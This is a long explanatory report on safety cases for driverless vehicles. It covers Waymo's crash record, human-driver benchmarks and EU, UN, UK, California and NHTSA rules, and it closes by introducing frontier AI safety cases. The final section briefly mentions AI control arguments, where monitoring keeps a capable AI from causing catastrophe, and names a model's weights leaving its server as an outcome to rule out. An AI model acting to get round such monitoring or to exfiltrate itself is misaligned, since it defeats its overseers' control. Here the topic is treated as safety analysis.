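A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different kind of assumption. Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said publicly that these requests spiked, and the delays left cars standing in the road.

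Invented rates show how this can happen. If each of 829 cars asks for help once every ten hours and each answer takes a minute, one or two workers are busy at any time. If each car asks once every ten minutes, 83 workers are busy. The claim "a remote worker answers promptly" can be true for years, then fail one evening when a power cut makes all the cars ask at once. UL's scope text mentions traffic signals losing power, in an example about a crowd at a fire.

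TÜV SÜD had confirmed the month before that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice. Waymo's account of that audit mentions training, implementation and a site visit of several days, but no test of a sudden peak in demand. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give the cars information about outages and adapt checks from its early deployments. That is the right kind of correction because it addresses an assumption that the fleet had outgrown.

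### Scoring the driverless cases

| Feature | UL 4600 | Waymo and Aurora, as far as outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Required, with long lists of prompts | Both describe their methods; neither publishes its full hazard log |
| Explicit argument | Required | Aurora publishes claims; Waymo publishes the method for writing them |
| Defined system and context | Required, including support services | A separate case for each kind of operation at Aurora; the driverless ride service at Waymo |
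| Acceptance criterion | Left to the author of the case | Set by the company, though Waymo also has to justify each one |
| Upkeep through life | Required, with indicators to test the claims | Both promise it; recalls show changes to software, not to arguments |
| Accountable duty holder | A voluntary standard cannot create one | The company, under ordinary vehicle law |
| Reviewer who can refuse | An independent assessor, who may be an employee | Aurora's board of executives; Waymo's internal reviewers |

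UL 4600's biggest improvement on the published frameworks is in keeping the safety case up to date. Neither the original regimes nor the FDA had a systematic way to detect that a claim had become false between reviews. Performance indicators could provide one, and they would be useful well outside the car industry.

A reviewer under UL 4600 has much less power than HSE had offshore. An employee who assesses a case can withhold a signature, but the standard is voluntary, so the company can launch without that signature. Aurora's executives can also refuse to sign, and they have good reasons to avoid a fatal crash, but they answer to investors who are waiting for driverless trucks. California's permits add an outside check. The state did suspend Cruise's permits, but only after somebody had been seriously hurt.

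## Comparison with human drivers as an acceptance criterion

Under UL 4600, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and neither Aurora's "acceptably safe" nor Waymo's "absence of unreasonable risk" contains a number. The usual way to set a number is to compare the automated driving system (ADS) with human drivers. The car industry calls this criterion positive risk balance, which requires an ADS to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces.

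### From a German ethics commission to ISO

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, engineers, philosophers and car company managers to write ethical rules for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules. Under the second, licensing an ADS is justifiable only if it promises at least to reduce harm compared with human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Under the third, risks that technology cannot avoid do not rule out a licence if the balance is positive.

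A positive balance was only the minimum for a licence, and the commission added other duties. The aim is to keep reducing harm until there is none. The state must license and monitor the systems, and cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Manufacturers must also keep improving cars they have already delivered, where this is possible and reasonable.

The idea spread quickly. In 2020, an expert group of the European Commission also stressed reducing accident risk, and ISO published Technical Report 4804, on developing and validating ADSs, which includes the same principle that an ADS should be at least as safe as a human driver. The fullest critique is *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), by Philip Koopman, who led the technical work on UL 4600, and the law professor William Widen. They write that the German car industry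 has used positive risk balance as its "guiding star".

Later accounts sometimes narrow the commission's wording. Nina Kauffmann of BMW takes the commission to require proof that an ADS will cause fewer collisions, but the commission wrote about harm. An ADS could have half as many collisions as human drivers and still hurt more people if its collisions were more severe.

### Four tests for one car

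Regulators have other tests to choose from. According to Koopman and Widen, the prevailing one is the absence of unreasonable risk in the United States and the European Union, and ALARP in Britain. But Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", and a 2021 UN regulation on automated lane keeping uses a similar standard.

A hypothetical robotaxi shows how the tests differ. Human drivers in its city average 4 injury crashes per million miles, while those who are sober, rested and attentive average 2.5. The robotaxi averages 3, and many of its crashes happen because it turns left too late in front of oncoming traffic. A £500 sensor would reduce its rate to 2.4.

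| Test | What the regulator compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | 3 crashes with 4 for all drivers | Pass |
| Careful and competent driver | 3 crashes with 2.5 for attentive drivers | Fail |
| ALARP | The cost of the sensor with the harm it prevents | Fail until the company fits it |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | The late left turns, considered separately | Possible recall |

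Over 300,000 miles the sensor would prevent 0.18 injury crashes, a saving of £9,000 if each crash costs £50,000. Under ALARP, the company would therefore have to fit the sensor even if the robotaxi already matched the careful driver.

The careful driver is a better standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers and so sets a low bar. But a careful driver's crash rate is much harder to measure. Police record crashes, and public agencies estimate how far everybody drives, but nobody knows how many of those miles people drove while drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo gives this as its reason for comparing its crash rate with that of all drivers. It uses its model of an attentive driver only to test how well its software avoids collisions.

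### How many miles it takes

If an ADS kills people at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human rate, the fleet must drive enough miles without a death that this chance would be only 5% at the human rate. Since e^−3 is about 0.05, the required number of miles is about 3 divided by the human rate.

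American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so the answer is about 275 million miles, as Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for RAND in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. This is also the easiest version of the task, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock worked out two harder versions, and did the same for injuries and crashes:

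| To show with 95% confidence that | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate lies within 20% of an estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

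Developers therefore compare injuries and damage, which are common enough to count. They must then assume that a car with fewer injury crashes will also have fewer fatal ones. This is plausible, but Koopman and Widen warn that a single faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes that earlier minor crashes did not predict.

Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive enough miles before launch, and that is still true. Driving enough miles after launch has become more feasible. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and Waymo (2026) reported that it was adding more than 4 million a week, about ten times the pace of the hypothetical fleet in Kalra and Paddock's RAND study.

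That total is close to 275 million but does not settle whether the cars reduce deaths. One death in a crash involving the fleet would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. If the cars' true death rate is 80% below the 2013 national rate, they would have about an 87% chance of showing an improvement on that rate with 580 million miles. Waymo would reach that mileage around the end of 2027 at its present pace. The national rate is also the wrong comparison for city streets. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low.

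### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers have published a series of comparisons with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

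Waymo updates the comparison regularly on its website. Over the 271.3 million miles, it reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer with any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The table shows crashes with any reported injury, by type.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
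| Front-to-rear, with another vehicle | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes are about half of Waymo's total. Koopman and Widen had warned that robotaxis might brake in ways that surprise the driver behind, and that a company counting only the crashes it caused would miss the problem because the other driver gets the blame. These crashes are a real weakness, but Waymo still has 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than expected, counting crashes regardless of fault.

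The "expected" column depends on how Waymo builds the human benchmark. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

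People also fail to report many crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for all these results. The published reduction in serious crashes implies about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any reported injury, about 183 against a predicted 1,024, it runs from 79% to 85%. These intervals cover only random variation in the number of crashes. They don't account for error in the benchmark or for a few cases that Waymo has marked "unknown" while it waits for police reports. Three more serious crashes would lower the estimated reduction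 in serious crashes from 95% to about 90%.

An empty robotaxi has no one inside to injure, so injury figures overstate how safe robotaxis are. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries.

The comparison leaves out some harm because Waymo counts a crash only if something hit its car, and only on surface streets. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which draws on reports of 78 of the more serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, describes a freeway crash that the comparison would not include. An SUV tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

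### Checks by others

Waymo publishes the data behind its figures, so others can repeat the calculation. The most independent check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers read the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

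The researchers may have misjudged individual crashes, but they would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 of them for the true record to be no better than that of human drivers.

The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. For San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes on its own page. The two San Francisco figures are compatible, because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property and covered an earlier period.

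NetChoice, a technology industry group, points out that the insurer Swiss Re reached the same conclusion by another method. Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Swiss Re worked with Waymo, so its study is less independent than the IIHS study.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver in these cities. The evidence doesn't cover other companies, because they don't publish their driverless mileage and IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

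### Which human is the baseline

Koopman and Widen's first objection is that there is no single "human driver". Koopman (2024) notes that the death rate per mile varies by a factor of 3.4 between American states and that the average car is about 12 years old. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous class of road has about five times the death rate of the safest. A company that compared a new car on dry city streets with the national average would credit its driving system with differences due to the roads, the weather and the age of the cars.

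Waymo's local benchmark addresses much of this problem. Its expected rate of injury crashes is 6.7 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.5 in Los Angeles, so the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark does not adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose the average car has 4 crashes per million miles and a new car with automatic emergency braking has 3. A company adds steering software to the new car, and its rate rises by 11%, to 3.33. The car still crashes 17% less often than average, but people would be safer with the steering software off. The 11% comes from a study of a driver-assistance feature, which found that early users crashed that much more often with the feature on.

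Swiss Re tested whether newer equipment explained Waymo's advantage by comparing Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, nearly as large as in the broader comparison, so newer equipment explains very little of the advantage.

Another possible baseline is the driver a robotaxi would replace. A report by Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, says the claim is wrong. Waymo's published driverless miles come from other cities, so any such comparison partly reflects differences between New York's streets and theirs. Cities should still want to know whether robotaxis are safer than the professional drivers they replace, because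 those drivers may be much safer than average.

### When one group's risk rises

A lower total can hide a higher risk for some people. Take an invented city and count serious injuries per 100 million miles:

| Group | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 12 | 18 |
| Cyclists | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 65 |

The robotaxis rarely hit other cars, but they are slow to detect pedestrians in the dark. Total harm falls by 35%, so the balance of risks is positive, even though pedestrians are 50% more likely to be seriously injured. Pedestrians benefit only if they also ride in cars.

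Changes in rare events also take more miles to detect. The company would have a four-in-five chance of demonstrating the overall improvement after about 44 million miles, but it would need about 240 million to have the same chance of demonstrating the increase in harm to pedestrians. For the nearly 200 million miles in between, it could truthfully announce a statistically significant reduction in overall harm while the increase for pedestrians might still be unproven.

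The German commission had recognised part of this difficulty when it discussed how to program a car for unavoidable crashes. It wrote that software which minimises the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will suffer a side effect. The European expert group went further, recommending that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if total risk falls.

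Waymo's record does not show this pattern, since its injury crashes with pedestrians are 93% below the benchmark. But Koopman and Widen also worry about road workers, children, people with impaired mobility and people with darker skin, and seven crashes are too few to show whether any of these groups fares worse than other pedestrians.

### Careless driving behind a good average

In court, a good driving record does not excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills somebody. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want regulators to hold software to the same standard of care as a human driver in each case, with the manufacturer responsible.

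The school bus violations that led to Waymo's December 2025 recall are a good example of dangerous driving that a comparison of average crash rates can miss. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* reports another violation as late as 12 January 2026. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone does not appear in crash statistics, so the average could stay excellent until a car hit a child.

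Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that the public will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. He lists five mistakes in the Cruise crash of October 2023 and guesses that readers would find the last one, driving off with a woman trapped under the car, the hardest to forgive in a human driver. He is forecasting public opinion, and people's confidence in their own driving is a poor guide to policy.

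The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies to critics who cite mistakes that no human would make, such as driving into floodwater. It asks how often these happen compared with the dangerous things that humans do and robotaxis don't. That is the right question when deciding whether to allow the cars at all, but it is a weak defence of a particular fault, because the company can usually fix the fault and keep the benefit. American regulators already treat particular faults separately from overall safety. Koopman and Widen cite the recall of Tesla cars for rolling through stop signs, which did not depend on whether the cars had fewer crashes overall.

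### Software updates

A company can alter every car in its fleet overnight, far faster than a human driver's habits change. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software, so they don't strictly measure the safety of any version now on the road. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that splitting them by version would weaken the statistics. It adds that researchers routinely combine data from different manufacturers' products when studying features such as automatic braking.

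Those products do not change every few weeks, but the statistical argument, which was sound when the fleet was small, is weaker now. The fleet drives about 16 million miles in four weeks. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes and Waymo about 11. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, it would have about 21, and the increase would probably be detectable within a month. Waymo could publish injury crashes by software version, which would answer much of the objection. Publishing them would not help with a fault that hurts many people in the first few days.

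### How much better than a human

Positive risk balance does not specify how much safer than a human driver an automated car must be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND report that popularised the argument that cars should be released once they are 10% safer than human drivers, because waiting would lead to more deaths. They also cite a survey in which people would tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept one only if it were a hundred times as safe.

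Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents two opposing views of self-driving cars. A surgeon who treats crash victims argues for robotaxis on public health grounds, citing more than 39,000 American road deaths in a year. Critics who wrote a book on automated driving object to trials that have killed and injured people who never agreed to take part.

The case for an early launch is strongest when the cars are already safer than human drivers. If they are more dangerous at first and the company expects them to improve, today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of later ones. Waymo's figures support the claim that its cars are already safer in terms of injuries. A new company has no such figures when it starts driverless operation, and at that stage Koopman is right that one company's record does not apply to another.

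### What the comparison adds and drops

The main advantage of comparing autonomous vehicles with human drivers is that the baseline is measurable and comes from outside the company. An executive can decide that a car is "acceptably safe", but has no control over how many people human drivers injured in Phoenix. The original safety case regimes had no similar baseline, because major accidents at nuclear sites and on oil platforms are too rare to give a usable rate. The baseline also tends to get stricter. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. A car company therefore cannot rely on last decade's comparison, whereas an infusion pump maker can meet its standard by matching an old pump.

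Judging a robotaxi only against human drivers drops the duty to keep reducing risk. Once it beats them, the criterion gives its maker no reason to fit a £500 sensor that would make it safer still. The German commission kept that duty by setting a goal of eliminating harm and demanding continuous improvement, but the shorthand "safer than a human driver" leaves it out. A regulator could restore it by treating the comparison as a minimum and applying ALARP, or a similar test, beyond it.

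The comparison also can't replace the safety case, because the evidence arrives only after the cars are on the road.

A baseline of this kind is usable only under certain conditions:

- Somebody has already measured the harm that people cause in the same activity, and how much of the activity there is. Police and transport agencies have done this for driving, while frontier AI has no comparable baseline.
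- Both sides of the comparison use the same definition of harm and the same unit, as Waymo's count of crashed vehicles does.
- The human figures come from similar places and conditions.
- The harm is common enough to measure before the decision that depends on it. Injuries now meet this condition for Waymo, and deaths do not.
- The company reports results for each group at risk and for each major version of the system.
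- Outsiders can get the data. IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, and it could calculate a rate for Waymo only because Waymo volunteers its mileage.

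## Regulators that ask for an autonomous vehicle safety case

Waymo and Aurora wrote their safety cases voluntarily, but since 2022 several governments have begun to put the safety case, or something close to it, into vehicle law. Most of these governments already had to approve vehicles before anyone could sell or operate them.

### Approval before sale in the European Union

In the European Union, a manufacturer cannot sell a type of car until a national authority approves it. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how this works for fully automated vehicles. In the regulation's preamble, the European Commission wrote that the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use. An authority might, for example, ask how the automated driving system responds when a child runs out between parked cars at various speeds and distances. *EU ADS Type Approval*, a summary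 by kvynlim on a personal website, says regulators also expect an application to cover operating conditions, the safety concept, software updates, data recording and monitoring in use.

The list includes most parts of a safety case, but not an argument that the right scenarios were chosen. A situation that nobody thought of, such as the pedestrian trapped under Cruise's car, would go untested.

The approvals are also limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The Commission had planned to write rules for unlimited production by July 2024. It began to lift the limit only in March 2026, through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), and only for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself a short distance to a parking space. For comparison, Waymo's recall of December 2025 covered more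 than 3,000 cars, about as many as the EU limit allows for one type in two years.

### The UN regulation

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The manufacturer must run a safety management system and demonstrate that its automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this involves testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a "comprehensive safety case", and monitoring after launch.

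The drafters deliberately avoided a pass mark. A co-chair of the drafting group told the Forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, makes the same point and says the drafting took roughly ten years.

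The Forum adopted two texts because countries regulate cars in two ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it covers cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheelers. The other text is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law. The UN's cybersecurity regulation for cars took effect seven months after the Forum adopted it in June 2020. On the same timetable, Regulation 185 would apply from about January 2027.

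An authority can refuse approval under Regulation 185, but the term "unreasonable risk" leaves it a lot of discretion, so two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. Countries that apply a UN regulation normally recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could take its case to whichever authority it expects to be easiest to persuade. The UN's draft guidance on assessing safety cases might reduce these differences, but it adds no new obligations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the beginning of a framework and not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

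### Britain's statement of safety principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a scheme in which a vehicle needs type approval, then an authorisation to drive itself, and regulators continue to supervise it in use (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

The Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. They must have "particular regard" to it when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, and they must assess the performance of self-driving vehicles against it every year, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles*. The draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, has ten principles. Its aim is a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

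The yearly assessment is a sensible addition, because vehicles build up a crash record only after launch. It still needs a measure of how often careful drivers crash. In 2025 the government asked the public how to measure safety performance.

British law does not yet require anyone to submit a safety case for a self-driving car, because ministers still have to make the secondary legislation. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the minister told Parliament's Transport Committee that the full framework would be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). An older route let ministers list a vehicle as automated, but the list was still empty in June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

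### California's permits

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved rules that require autonomous vehicle manufacturers to produce a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations. The rules also open the state to driverless trucks. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes the framework they impose on every manufacturer as "more rigorous". A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to deploy. It must drive 50,000 miles in each test phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

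Press accounts differ on whether manufacturers must submit the safety case to the DMV. Automotive Fleet writes that they must "prepare" one, while Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* writes that they must "submit" it. "Submit" seems the better reading, because Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports the DMV as saying that companies must provide the case to obtain a permit. A case that stayed in the company's files would give the DMV no grounds for refusing a permit.

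The test mileage is too short to replace the safety case. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles. A car with three times that rate would average one injury crash over the 50,000 test miles, and would have a 37% chance of finishing them without one. The DMV therefore has to rely on the safety case's argument and evidence, and on staff who can find the faults in them.

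The DMV can also take a permit away, as it did from Cruise in 2023. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules do not change its requirements.

### NHTSA's AV STEP proposal

NHTSA has no approval stage at which to ask for a safety case. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary program with a similar stage, called AV STEP. The proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), uses most of the MOD's definition of a safety case but requires the case to be "complete" instead of "compelling".

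An applicant would have hired an independent assessor to examine its safety case and report to NHTSA. The assessor would have had to cover nine aspects, including whether the case identified the risks comprehensively, whether its performance indicators had suitable thresholds, and whether the simulation tools were accurate. The assessor would also have had to examine the company on two questions central to the Tempe crash: whether managers trying to meet deadlines discouraged people from reporting problems, and whether the staff who supervised the vehicles were tired.

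NHTSA also tried to make the assessors independent. It would have rejected an assessor that an interested company owned, that held a stake in one, or whose fee depended on the result. Companies could not have used their own internal auditors, which UL 4600 allows. They would also have had to disclose any earlier assessment, so that NHTSA could see whether they had dropped one that was going badly. The company would still have chosen and paid the assessor, but these rules are stricter than those for any other vehicle safety case described so far.

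NHTSA expected to spend 953 staff hours reviewing each application, compared with the four hours a year it budgeted for reading every company's voluntary self-assessment. It could attach conditions and later suspend or revoke a company's participation.

But acceptance would mean only that the company had shown evidence of sound engineering processes and adequate resources, and "would not be an assurance of safety". A company that NHTSA turned away could still run its cars if they met existing federal standards and state law. Refusal would have mattered mainly to companies that needed an exemption, such as those building cars without steering wheels.

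### The objections to AV STEP

The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), told NHTSA that for most applicants the burdens "would outweigh the benefit". NHTSA's own estimates help to explain why. It estimated that taking part would cost about $212,000 a year and that an updated assessment would cost $100,000, one eighth of the cost of a full one, which implies about $800,000 for the initial, full assessment. A company whose cars already met federal standards would have paid these costs for a programme it did not need.

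The Alliance also objected on confidentiality grounds. NHTSA planned to publish much of what it received, and carmakers regard the type, number and position of a vehicle's sensors as trade secrets before launch. The concern is fair, but NHTSA could have addressed it by withholding those details, because a reader can follow an argument about what happens when a sensor fails without knowing who made it.

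The dispute over the assessors is harder to resolve. The Alliance doubted that independent bodies could assess safety cases, and it wanted manufacturers to certify their own, as they certify everything else under federal law. Self-certification works for brakes because the standard sets a stopping distance. NHTSA can buy a car, measure how far it takes to stop, and order a recall if it fails. A safety case has no such test, so if nobody outside the company reads it, certification shows only that the company believes its own argument.

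The Alliance had a better point when it asked for an objective standard. NHTSA had already written in its proposal that minimum standards might be needed in the future, but that the "data, methods, and metrics" to support them did not yet exist. NHTSA hoped to collect these through AV STEP.

Carmakers also questioned whether NHTSA could process so much information. NHTSA expected to spend about 10,300 hours a year on the whole programme, equivalent to about five full-time staff, with an average of 17 companies taking part. Britain's offshore safety division had 226 staff after its first year, but it had to accept or reject a safety case for every installation.

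Safety groups pushed in the other direction. The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory because it believed "unproven" technology should not operate on public roads, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the proceedings, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote. It concluded that participation would be "minimal", and it cited disagreement over the assessors and over how federal and state rules should fit together. When it wrote the proposal, NHTSA had considered an easier entry level but rejected it because it did not want to raise participation by weakening the review. The withdrawal suggests that a voluntary programme could not combine wide participation with serious review. A company that can operate without permission has little reason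 to pay for a strict review, and a lenient one would give the public little information.

### What followed AV STEP

NHTSA has since concentrated on removing obstacles to driverless cars. It is preparing guidance to speed up exemptions, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reports that the agency sought comments on a request from Amazon's Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis without steering wheels. NHTSA has also proposed changing the brake standard so that a driverless car need not have a brake pedal, while keeping the required stopping distances.

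Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration is working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Sidley describes NHTSA's work on the behaviour an automated driving system must master as at the "pre-rule stage". In late 2026, Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* reported that there were still no clear nationwide safety rules.

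A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would go further and require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. PolicyRisk's online summary, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, adds that manufacturers would need a safety case for each version of an automated driving system before selling it, and that the government would have to issue a final rule on safety cases by 30 September 2027. That rule would have to define a "version", because companies may update their software every few weeks.

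Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to an earlier draft. According to Smart Cities Dive, he told a House hearing that companies would not have to routinely submit their cases to NHTSA. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) added that the draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". This was the draft's main weakness, because if nobody has to read the case before launch, regulators are likely to ask for it after a crash, when it can help the investigation but is too late to prevent the crash.

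Congress Docket's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists a subcommittee session on 10 February 2026 as the latest action. The replacement text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) has no section heading that mentions a safety case, though its section on new safety requirements could still require one.

### What made the safety case binding

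| Regime | What the company provides | Reviewer | Test | Power to refuse or withdraw | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | Technical file and scenario tests | National approval authority | No unreasonable risk | Yes | In force, mostly for small series |
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety case, test results, safety management system | National approval authority | No unreasonable risk | Yes | Adopted June 2026 |
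| Britain's 2024 Act | Not yet settled | Government | Careful and competent human driver | Yes | Full framework due late 2027 |
| California | Structured safety case and test mileage | DMV | Safety of hardware, software and operations | Yes | Adopted April 2026 |
| AV STEP | Independent assessor's report on the safety case | NHTSA | Sound processes and adequate resources | Only from the programme | Withdrawn June 2026 |
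| SELF DRIVE Act | Safety case, available to regulators | NHTSA, with no routine review | Left to a later rule | No approval stage | In committee |

The voluntary stage helped regulators develop their rules and proposals. The UN drafters built on their own non-binding guidelines. When NHTSA asked for ideas in 2020, consumer advocates, New York City and Waymo all encouraged it to collect and review safety cases. NHTSA's later AV STEP proposal cited UL 4600 as an example of a framework. By then the agency could also point to the use of safety cases in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices.

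However, voluntary practice did not produce a legal duty by itself. American companies had published self-assessments and safety case frameworks for years, and federal law still requires neither. California now requires a safety case, but it already had a permit system, which it had used against Cruise after a serious crash. The crash may have encouraged the DMV to ask for more, but the permit system allowed it to do so.

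Because there was no agreed test for driving software, authorities that had to approve vehicles before sale needed some other basis for their decisions, and the UN drafters gave them the safety case. NHTSA did not have to decide anything before launch, so it could wait for better measures while the vehicles were already on the road.

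## The argument from precedent for frontier AI safety cases

AI researchers proposed safety cases for frontier models in 2024 because, much like the vehicle regulators, they had no agreed test. Experts were calling on developers to prove that their systems were safe, and a California bill would have required a "positive safety determination", but nobody had spelled out what the proof should contain. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) tried to fill that gap in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*.

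### How the argument entered AI governance

Clymer and colleagues introduce the safety case as "a method of presenting safety evidence used in six industries in the UK". They then adapt failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique that lists the ways each part of a system can fail and traces the consequences. The developer describes the AI system and where it will run, and turns "it won't cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the server. It then argues that no part of the system is likely to cause these outcomes, either alone or together with other parts. The developer can use four kinds of argument:

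- Inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the AI might be able to, but measures around it, such as monitoring, prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the AI could cause great harm but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

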